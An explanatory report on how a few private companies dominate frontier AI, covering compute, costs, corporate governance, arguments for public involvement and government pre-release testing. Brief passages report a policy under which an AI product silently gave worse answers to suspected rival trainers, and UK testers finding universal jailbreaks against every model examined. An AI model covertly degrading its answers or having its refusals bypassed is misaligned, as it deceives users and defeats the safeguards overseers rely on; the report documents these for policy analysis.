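# Government, academic and civil-society involvement in frontier AI as a response to concentration among a few private developers

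## How few developers build the most advanced AI, and why?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all frontier developers, the organisations that train these models, are private companies. In the United States they are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the AI arm of SpaceX (formerly xAI), and a group of Chinese firms follows some months behind. These companies decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it. Many people want governments, universities and civil society (groups that are neither government nor business, such as charities, unions and campaign groups) to have a part in that work. Their usual reason is concentration, meaning that a few organisations, or a few people within them, control most of the capacity to build frontier AI. The degree of concentration depends a good deal on whether one counts models,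 chips, money or votes.

### Making a frontier model

Building an advanced AI model starts with compute, the computing power that trains and runs it, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A developer buys or rents the chips, then gathers text, code, images and other data. Some of the data comes from the public internet, some comes from private sources, and some is synthetic, meaning that an AI model produced it. Researchers run small experiments to find out which designs and mixes of data are worth trying at a larger scale.

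The final training run begins only after this. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors. These parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that determine what the model outputs. In post-training, engineers refine the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, test the model for skills, faults and dangers. Finally, the developer releases the model. Most US frontier developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that others can run and modify the models.

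The developer's managers make almost all of these decisions. They set the budget for chips, pick the data, judge whether an experiment worked and choose the release date. The law limits their choices, and so do suppliers, since a cloud company can only rent out the chips it has.

The final training run takes only a small part of the money a developer spends on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which roughly a tenth went to final runs for released models. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A rival trying to match OpenAI from scratch would have to pay for failures as well as the successful run, though one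 that could learn from OpenAI's results might avoid many of those failures.

### The leaders and the models behind them

The simplest way to measure concentration is to look at who makes the best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking on 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open-weight. Looking back on 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models and found far more providers of open ones.

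The lead in frontier AI changes hands. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI led that index with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google overtook it with Gemini 3 Pro in November. OpenAI retook the lead with GPT-5.2 in December, Google with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and OpenAI again two weeks later with GPT-5.4 Pro. By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a different index. Some of these leads were too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by about a quarter of a point, while the uncertainty range on each score spans more than ten points. The changes in lead are decent evidence that no company has a monopoly, but weaker evidence against concentration, because the same three companies did all the overtaking.

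Open-weight models are the better counter-argument, because a short list of leaders matters less if anyone can download a model nearly as good as the leader's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, only because nobody had published a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average lag for the months after January 2026 at four months.

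Other methods give longer lags. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) to measure how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each score threshold. The gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret. The gap had been growing since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, likewise put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier after testing it in April 2026.

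The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open models train, deliberately or carelessly, on material that resembles the public tests. This is a reason to give the private tests more weight, but they have two flaws that would make the gap look too large. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, whose bugs can lower the scores, and OpenAI had access to one of the supposedly private benchmarks. The longer estimates also predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the true lag in December 2026 could be anywhere from three months to most of a year.

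These figures leave out models that companies have finished but not released, and Raschka notes that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Published weights let more people use and alter a model, but do little to help them build the next one. Some followers also rely directly on the leaders' models, and they can stay close behind only while there is a leader to copy. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, a practice known as distillation.

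### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Compute is the input that outsiders can measure best, and the results are mixed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers had available in December 2025. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same peak speed.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% range |
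|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceX's AI arm | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working stock at around 16 million, so the five developers would have about 38% of it. Both figures depend on a guess that chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation. If they take two, the working stock falls to 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half. Either way, much of the world's AI compute was used for other purposes, which were running open-weight models, serving second-tier developers, or choosing what appears in social media feeds.

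Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, mostly from those five companies. The firms that own the hardware and the firms that develop AI on it therefore hold different kinds of power over the same machines, and no single percentage measures both. Google and Meta belong to both groups.

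All of these numbers are a year old, and the trend since then favours the largest developers. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20% of the total and kept growing at those relative rates, they would double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI presents this as a naive illustration, and it assumes that chip factories and lenders can keep up with that growth.

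### What it costs

The most expensive AI training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Epoch AI estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Such estimates cover only hardware wear and electricity during the run itself, and leave out experiments, salaries and the cost of securing a data centre. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

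Company budgets are a better measure of the cost of staying at the frontier. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related facilities between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. China's six leading AI firms, by contrast, earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

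Investors have so far been willing to pay. OpenAI said in March 2026 that a funding round had valued it at $852 billion. Anthropic announced a valuation of $965 billion in late May (Michigan Public, 2026), and in October it filed an S-1, the form a US company submits before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, finds that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) highlights $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

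Valuations reflect expectations about the future, and commitments are spread over years, so neither measures money already spent. But they give a fair idea of what a newcomer would have to promise suppliers to get a place in the queue.

### Why the field stays small

Economists would expect few firms in an industry with this cost structure. Training a model is a very large one-time expense, while answering each customer's question afterwards costs little, so the company with the most customers can achieve the lowest training cost per customer. *Neural Network Effects*, an essay published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, adds that the same model can serve many industries, from copy-editing to medical diagnosis, which spreads the training cost over even more customers. A firm that wants to compete has to pay for training before it finds customers.

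The essay also records the best evidence against this story. By October 2024, 14 companies had produced models better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut its price for generating text by 92% in about a year and a half. Companies were competing so hard that some barely covered their running costs. Cheaper alternatives still exist. In Mozilla's August 2026 comparison, an open model scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30% of the price. This competition benefits customers and is hard to reconcile with a cartel. But it may still be true that very few firms can afford to build the next generation of models, and low prices for the previous generation make it harder for a newcomer to earn back its training costs.

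AI chips are so scarce that money alone does not secure them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the big cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and would still fall short of demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that the world's capacity to run models grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026. When supply is this short, suppliers serve large buyers with long contracts first. Anthropic expanded its agreements with Amazon and Google in April, added the cloud company CoreWeave, and then agreed to rent a whole data centre from SpaceX for up to $15 billion a year.

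Skilled researchers are scarce too. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model to research staff, compared with 47–67% for hardware and a few per cent for energy. When Meta decided in 2025 that it had fallen behind, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages that few universities or ministries can match. Data is also becoming scarce, since developers are approaching the limits of publicly available text, and companies with many users have a private supply.

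Developers also have ties to the cloud companies. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with chips and own part of it, and Google also competes with it. The INET essay warns that a supplier in that position could withhold compute or data from rivals. So far, suppliers seem to prefer the income. Google rents chips to OpenAI, and SpaceX leased its data centre to Anthropic while training a competing model. It is impossible to tell from existing contracts whether suppliers would still prefer the income if they thought one rival was about to take a permanent lead.

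That possibility comes from the last cause, the use of AI to do AI research. A company whose models speed up its own engineers can build the next model sooner, and the next one speeds them up more. INET's essay described such "intelligence feedback loops" as a potential force. By October 2026, in Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's core strategy was to close this loop, and the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. If the loop proves strong, a three-month lag will mean a growing gap in capability, because the leader will make more progress each month than the follower. So far the evidence is mixed. The LessWrong analysis found a widening gap between open and closed models, which is consistent with a strong loop, but Kimi K3.1 Pro came within about two months of the frontier at its release.

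### Control inside one company

Few people hold power within each of these companies, which a count of companies does not show. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes in unusual detail how power is held at one leading developer, which has five classes of stock.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Anthropic share that carries no claim on profits but lets its trustees elect and remove a majority of the company's board. Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent and to have no financial interest in the company. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A fifth seat is empty.

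Another single share belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of the remaining directors, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

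The public can buy ordinary shares with one vote each, but Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Amazon and Google hold stock with no votes, except where the law requires them. Employees get shares that let them vote only on certain matters. Those matters may prove important, because Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust.

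Anthropic's founders have a share of the votes that has little to do with their share of the company. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, or around 1.4% of the company by Lichtenberg's figures, and all seven together hold about a tenth. At SpaceX, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026), Elon Musk has over 80% of the votes and about 42% of the claim on profits. Unequal voting shares are common among technology companies (15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class), but a trust with power over the board is much rarer. The share structure determines who can replace the directors. It has less effect on when a model is released, since companies do not put that to a shareholder vote, and two of Anthropic's founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are its chief executive and president.

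## Why would concentration be a reason for others to take part?

Founders and managers decide when most products go on sale, and hardly anyone regards that as a political problem. People who want frontier AI to be an exception usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. A few firms make choices about frontier AI that affect almost everyone.
2. The people affected can neither check those choices nor influence them.
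3. The firms' incentives differ from the public's interests.
4. If outsiders took part in developing frontier AI, the results would be better.
5. Therefore outsiders should take part.

The facts about who owns the chips and who holds the votes are mainly relevant to the first premise. The second and third premises describe what is wrong with concentration. Only the fourth is about whether taking part would fix the problem, and people who make the argument tend to spend the least time on it. "Taking part" is also vague. It could mean testing a model, sitting on a company's board, owning its shares or building a rival model, and a reason for doing one may not be a reason for doing another.

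### Early versions of the argument

In 2021 the argument was mostly about information. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments measure AI continuously, as they do inflation or road traffic. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge and Jack Clark a co-founder of Anthropic. They thought governments' main way of learning about AI, consulting experts occasionally, was too haphazard and slow. They wanted officials to follow research, test products on the market for bias and other faults, and record who controlled the talent, data and compute, so that policymakers would know whom to regulate.

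They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would release harmful products that governments had no tools to deal with, and would pay for measurement schemes that suited their own interests. New products would keep surprising officials, who would respond with hurried and badly informed laws.

The prediction about surprise has held up fairly well. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the evidence of danger had become undeniable only in the previous few months. He pointed above all to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking skills could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He thought policymakers' first responses were at least a year behind the technology. But not every law was a hurried reaction, since by early 2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed laws to make frontier developers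 more open about their safety procedures and serious incidents.

Whittlestone and Clark asked for less access than later writers would. They wrote that governments would examine only what an ordinary customer could buy and would not seek privileged access to company secrets. That would exclude models that a company has built but not released, which outsiders now know least about.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022) described a widening gap between industry and universities. About ten years earlier, a graduate student had trained AlexNet, one of the larger AI models of its day, on a single desktop machine for a few thousand dollars. Since then, the compute used in the largest experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold, and universities' share of those experiments had fallen sharply. The largest free language models had between 6 and 20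 billion parameters, while companies had announced models with 100 to 530 billion. Ganguli and colleagues wanted governments to give academics free or subsidised compute through "national research clouds". They also suggested that a company could elect board members to represent civil society or academia.

They thought governments could easily afford the compute, because a frontier model then cost between $1 million and $10 million to train, while the Large Hadron Collider had cost $5 billion. That comparison is now out of date. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing and facilities at a rate that would use up $5 billion in less than two months.

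By 2023, two years after proposals for governments to measure AI, some people wanted governments to build the models themselves. *Build AI by the People, for the People*, an essay published that year on Schneier on Security, argued for a US programme to develop models that anyone could reuse. It argued that subsidies for start-ups would fail because start-ups rent their computing from the big technology companies and are often bought by them. It also rejected relying on non-profit groups, since their donors and leaders can change course, as OpenAI's did.

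### Five complaints and what each supports

At least five complaints lie behind the argument, and people often run them together.

One reason is legitimacy. Nobody gave the companies the authority to make such large choices, however well they make them. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that no one voted for machines designed to replace human labour, and that a democratic process would start with whether to build them at all. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, likewise accuses the companies of releasing dangerous technology without people's consent. Smartphones were also introduced without a vote, so this objection needs a reason to treat AI differently. Lovely accepts the companies' predictions about how powerful AI will become, and asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was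 merely open to giving governments a say in its use. The objection would be much weaker if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, but company leaders can hardly make that argument because they predict the opposite.

Concerns about legitimacy are a reason to give outsiders authority over the companies, through laws, board seats or a vote on whether a model is released. Funding university research would not address these concerns, because the researchers would still have no say in what the companies do. One government's involvement would not fully address them either. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and a person in Lagos has no more say over the US Commerce Department than over OpenAI.

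A developer's choices also put other people at risk, which economists call an externality. The developer collects the revenue from a new model but bears only part of the damage if someone uses it to attack a hospital that never did business with the company. Amodei's essay lists four such dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could hasten the other three. A company that delays releasing a model to make it safer loses customers, while everyone shares the benefit.

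All this supports safety standards, outside testing and a power to stop a release, but it has little to do with concentration. A hundred developers would also put bystanders at risk, probably more than five would, because the most careless of a hundred companies is likely to be worse than the most careless of five.

The companies also know things that outsiders don't. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) recounts a November 2026 Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether their companies could safely release some of their internal models at all. The report relied on more than two dozen sources, and legislatures need a better way to learn about such concerns. Two months earlier, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei had accused the industry of lying about the risks "for too long". Disclosure laws, government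 laboratories and access for independent researchers would all narrow this gap in knowledge, and none requires public ownership.

Concentration also creates market power. A company with few rivals can raise prices, turn customers away or favour its own products. Chatham House, a London research institute, warned in a 2024 essay that schools, charities and small businesses could end up with a single corporate offer. Prices have so far fallen steeply, so the worry is mostly about what the leading companies could do later. This worry is an argument for competition law, subsidised compute and publicly funded models that anyone can use. It is also an argument against requiring AI developers to have a licence, because if the paperwork cost $50 million, OpenAI could easily afford it but most start-ups would give up.

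Some people say that the public helped create AI. Universities produced many of the ideas behind it, and companies trained their models on text that millions of people wrote. Chatham House's essay compares this shared knowledge to a raw material that companies use without giving anything back, and suggests a levy on AI profits to pay for new writing and art.

Private companies also contributed to the research and tools that AI developers rely on. Google engineers invented the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and published it. Google and Facebook also gave away the main software tools for building AI. Drug companies rely on publicly funded science too, and governments mostly ask only for taxes in return. AI companies might owe more because their models compete with the writers and programmers whose work was used to train them. That would support a claim to a share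 of the money, through a levy, a tax or public shareholdings, or perhaps to cheap access for researchers, but having written some of the training data does not qualify anyone to judge whether a model is safe.

### What the companies' leaders say

Some heads of these companies agree with much of this argument. In November 2025, Amodei told CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments because they could use their products to brainwash their customers. A month later, according to Angelo's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026), he said that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the United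 Nations Security Council in September 2026 that powerful AI should remain under human control and international oversight.

That same month, a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. In the transcript Lovely reproduces, he said he would give it up to "the right combination of governments", then backed away from the phrase "handing over" and settled on oversight or joint governance by several elected governments. He worried that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company.

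How much weight these statements deserve depends on why they were made. Critics in Silicon Valley say that Amodei exaggerates the dangers to improve Anthropic's reputation, and he replies that such warnings are bad for business. The critics have a point, since a rich company may gain from rules its poorer rivals cannot afford. It is harder to see what a company gains by telling customers that it might brainwash them. So the statements are decent evidence that a few firms hold great power and that their incentives are a problem, but not that anyone else would make better decisions.

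Lovely's own objection is that joint governance may come too late. Amodei called it "the work of years", but has also written that AI equivalent to a country full of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2027. If both claims are right, the companies will have made the most important choices before anyone else can take part in them.

### Law, courts and customers

The people affected by AI companies already have some influence over them. Courts can make the companies pay damages, data protection and consumer laws apply to them, and customers can leave. Criticism also sometimes changes what they do. In mid-2026, researchers objected to an Anthropic policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model, and the company reversed it.

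But these checks are weakest where the argument relies on them most. Customers punish a company for high prices and bad answers, but they have much less reason to punish it for endangering other people. Researchers could object to Anthropic's policy only because they had found out about it.

Most law also applies late in a model's life. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) criticises the European Union's AI Act for sorting AI systems by what people use them for. Regulators then focus mainly on particular products, after the developer has settled what the underlying model can do. The criticism is slightly unfair, because the Act also has rules for general-purpose models, but *The Digital Gorilla* cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology mapping project that found the same pattern across AI regulation more widely. The evidence therefore supports only a weaker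 version of the premise, that people outside the companies have some influence, mostly as customers or after something has gone wrong, but very little over development itself.

### Are a few developers easier to oversee?

Another objection is that, if frontier AI is dangerous, having so few developers may be an advantage, because inspectors can visit five companies but not everyone who has downloaded a model. The law professor Frank Pasquale has described a strategy of accepting "digital gigantism" and regulating the largest companies. The Chatham House essay opposes this strategy but acknowledges that it may be gaining support.

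Ganguli and colleagues raised a version of this objection to their own proposal, noting that developers might find it harder to coordinate on safety if more organisations had large amounts of compute. They judged the added risk to be small because commercial incentives were increasing the number of developers anyway and academics had less reason to release products. That judgement still looks sound for universities, but it would not cover a government that built models to beat another government.

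The objection is right that five developers are easier to oversee than five hundred, but only if somebody has the authority to inspect them and the knowledge to understand what they find. That condition is a reason for government involvement.

Large companies can also be harder to discipline. Regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry come to serve the companies already in it, is a bigger danger when governments depend on those companies for advice. According to Chatham House's essay, parts of some governments treat the AI giants as the only ones they need to consult. Amodei himself cites the East India Company as a warning of what a business can become.

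Restrictions on access can make concentration worse. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, argued this in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026). He accepts that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but argues that each time a company limits access in the name of safety, a few private firms gain more control over who may work at the frontier and what research they may do. He writes that the deeper problem with the Anthropic policy researchers disliked was the company's assumption that the decision was its to make.

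Konwinski also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe, because medicine, aviation and engineering improved when many people could find and correct mistakes. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could use frontier-scale compute and the best models without joining a private laboratory. He concedes it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes a smaller budget would lead its researchers to ideas those companies had overlooked.

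Aviation is an awkward example for him because, although investigators share what they learn from crashes, an airliner cannot carry passengers without a government certificate. Amodei uses the same industry as his model for letting the government block a dangerous release. Error correction is a reason to let in many researchers, but not everyone. The commons would also need a gatekeeper to decide who could work with the most dangerous models. That gatekeeper would at least have no competing product to protect, which would improve on the present arrangement.

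### Antitrust, liability and open weights

A government worried about concentration could also attack it directly and stay out of AI development altogether.

Antitrust law lets governments block mergers, forbid some exclusive contracts and occasionally break companies up. It might stop a cloud company from using its stake in one developer to deny chips to the others. It is less useful when costs leave room for only a few firms. Splitting OpenAI into three would leave each company with about a third of the money and would not make the next model any cheaper to train.

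Antitrust cases are slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, won a ruling in August 2024 and got a decision on remedies in September 2025. More competition could also increase the pressure to release models early. If rivals agreed among themselves to slow down, they might be breaking antitrust law.

Liability is a better answer to the risks that developers impose on others, because a developer that has to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to prevent it. The state does not have to know how to prevent the harm, which is a serious advantage because the developer knows its models best.

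Liability works worst for the largest dangers. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and liability beyond what a company can pay does not deter it any further. Victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues add that the law often responds only after design choices have had effects that are hard to undo, and that individual claims do not address harms spread thinly across a society, such as a change in what people come to believe. Compulsory insurance would help with the unpaid damages, but it would also involve outsiders, because insurers would want to inspect the models before covering them.

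Advocates of open-weight models argue that these models spread power without putting an official in charge of it. The Chatham House essay treats decentralisation as a goal in its own right, comparable to antitrust. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, small organisations can adapt the model for far less than it costs to train one, and researchers can look for faults the developer missed.

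A developer that finds a dangerous ability after publishing a model's weights cannot recall the copies. The supply of open models also depends on companies' decisions. OpenAI initially made openness part of its identity but later abandoned it. The French start-up Mistral began in 2023 as an open-source laboratory, but by early 2024 it was keeping its largest new model closed.

The essay's best example of an alternative to development by a few private companies is BLOOM, an open language model comparable to GPT-3, which more than 1,000 researchers built and released in July 2022. They still relied on the state, however, because the project used a supercomputer that the French government had partly paid for, as Ganguli and colleagues mention.

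Competition law, lawsuits and open models would all do some good, but none would give the public a direct say in what companies develop. Direct involvement must improve on what these remedies could achieve, which is a higher standard than improving on no remedy at all.

### Would outsiders do better?

The argument therefore depends mostly on its fourth premise, that outsiders would improve matters, and there is some direct evidence for it. Whittlestone and Clark describe Gender Shades, a 2018 project that tested commercial face-analysis systems and found they worked less consistently for some genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response. The project had built on data and methods from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory. A year later, the laboratory published tests of more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant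 differences between demographic groups.

So outsiders with no shares and no veto got IBM to fix its product, but this was an easy case. A set of labelled photographs was enough to reveal the fault, and IBM had little to gain by leaving it alone. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its most profitable model could have much more to gain by leaving it in place.

The best evidence on the other side is about the limits of knowledge. Amodei repeats the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

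Amodei gives an example from Anthropic's own safety policy. He writes that when the company sets itself a rigid list of requirements for future models, the ones that matter little are very likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. If the people who build the models are this bad at predicting what will matter, officials will probably be no better, and a legislature takes longer to correct its mistakes than a company does. Amodei still wants binding rules, now that some of the risks are clear. His example is a reason to involve outsiders who can learn quickly and to write rules that officials can revise.

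Outsiders also have interests of their own. Ganguli and colleagues expected academics to care more about knowledge than profit, which is a good reason to trust their research but a weaker one to trust them with a release decision. A government may want to win an election or an arms race. The essay on Schneier on Security concedes that the US government does not genuinely reflect the public's interests and that public AI might be worse and slower to improve, but still concludes that the technology companies are too untrustworthy to have AI to themselves. That may be true of the companies, but showing that a public programme would do better also requires estimating what the programme would get wrong.

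Someone who cares mainly about legitimacy could reply that the public has a right to make its own mistakes. This makes the premise easier to defend, but it requires the outsiders to represent the public, and it is not obvious who does. A government agency, a university and a campaign group each represent only some of the people a model affects.

The premise also gets harder to defend as outsiders gain power. A company can ignore a mistaken report from a university, but if an agency with a veto makes the same mistake, customers may wait months for a useful model.

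One response is to avoid trusting any single outsider. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a system, modelled on the constitutional separation of powers, in which citizens, states, companies and the most advanced AI systems check one another. They count these AI systems as a fourth force in society. Amodei, who works inside an AI company, similarly wants checks on both governments and companies. Under such a system, outsiders would not have to be wiser than Anthropic or OpenAI, as long as they noticed different mistakes and could act on them in time. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, which leaves out China.

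## What can governments check or stop before a model is released?

Government testers in the United States and Britain examine some frontier models before release, by agreement with the companies. A bad result does not oblige anyone to cancel the release. However, a US government directive kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for about two and a half weeks in June 2026. The directive relied on export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, rather than on any law about AI.

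### What a state tester does

CAISI leads the unclassified part of this work in the United States. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had earlier tested face recognition systems. CAISI first reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, when CAISI also said it had renegotiated the older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. In September, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though many people still use the old initials.

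Testers need more access than customers have, because a model on sale will normally refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, which reveals little about whether it could. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers therefore often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. To measure the underlying ability, testers might have such a version attack a mock company network and record how far it gets, or ask it to correct a faulty laboratory procedure and compare its answer with a specialist's. They test the safeguards separately, by trying to get the finished product to help with something it should refuse. A model with dangerous skills may still be fit for release if its safeguards hold, and weak safeguards matter less on a model that can't do much harm.

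According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and also looks for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. Loss of human control over AI systems is not among the risks listed, perhaps because it is much harder to demonstrate in a test.

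The results go to the developer and to officials from other agencies, who can join the tests and give feedback through a government task force called TRAINS. Some testing takes place in classified settings. CAISI tells the public much less. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, but its announcement gave no results. It has disclosed more about Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

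If a model does badly, the developer decides whether to fix it, delay it or release it anyway. NIST describes the purpose of the agreements as "voluntary product improvements", and sometimes voluntary fixes are enough. In July 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together they could have let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But like IBM's correction of its face-analysis system, this was an easy case, and it is weak evidence of what a developer would do if the only remedy were to shelve a profitable model.

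The UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, also depends on companies' cooperation. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets round a model's refusals, for every system they had examined. But the work had become harder: testers took about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later.

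A company can attack its own safeguards, but only a tester with access to several companies' models can establish that all their safeguards fail. The institute could also show that work on safeguards makes them harder to break, which helps a government decide what to demand. Seven hours of expert work would still not deter a hostile state. A test that finds nothing is also weaker evidence than one that finds a flaw, because thousands of people will keep trying to break the model after release, with more time than the testers had.

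### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

By spring 2026 the newest models could find and exploit software flaws so quickly that the White House wanted its security agencies to see them early. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology leaders, including David Sacks, the White House's former "AI czar" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

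The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials pushed for 14. Trump signed a version with 30 days on 2 June. Defense One's headline was *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", who use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The public gets access after these partners, so customers could wait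 longer than 30 days.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the choice of the NSA over a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA knows more about hacking than almost anyone, but its work includes breaking into foreign computers, so it may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

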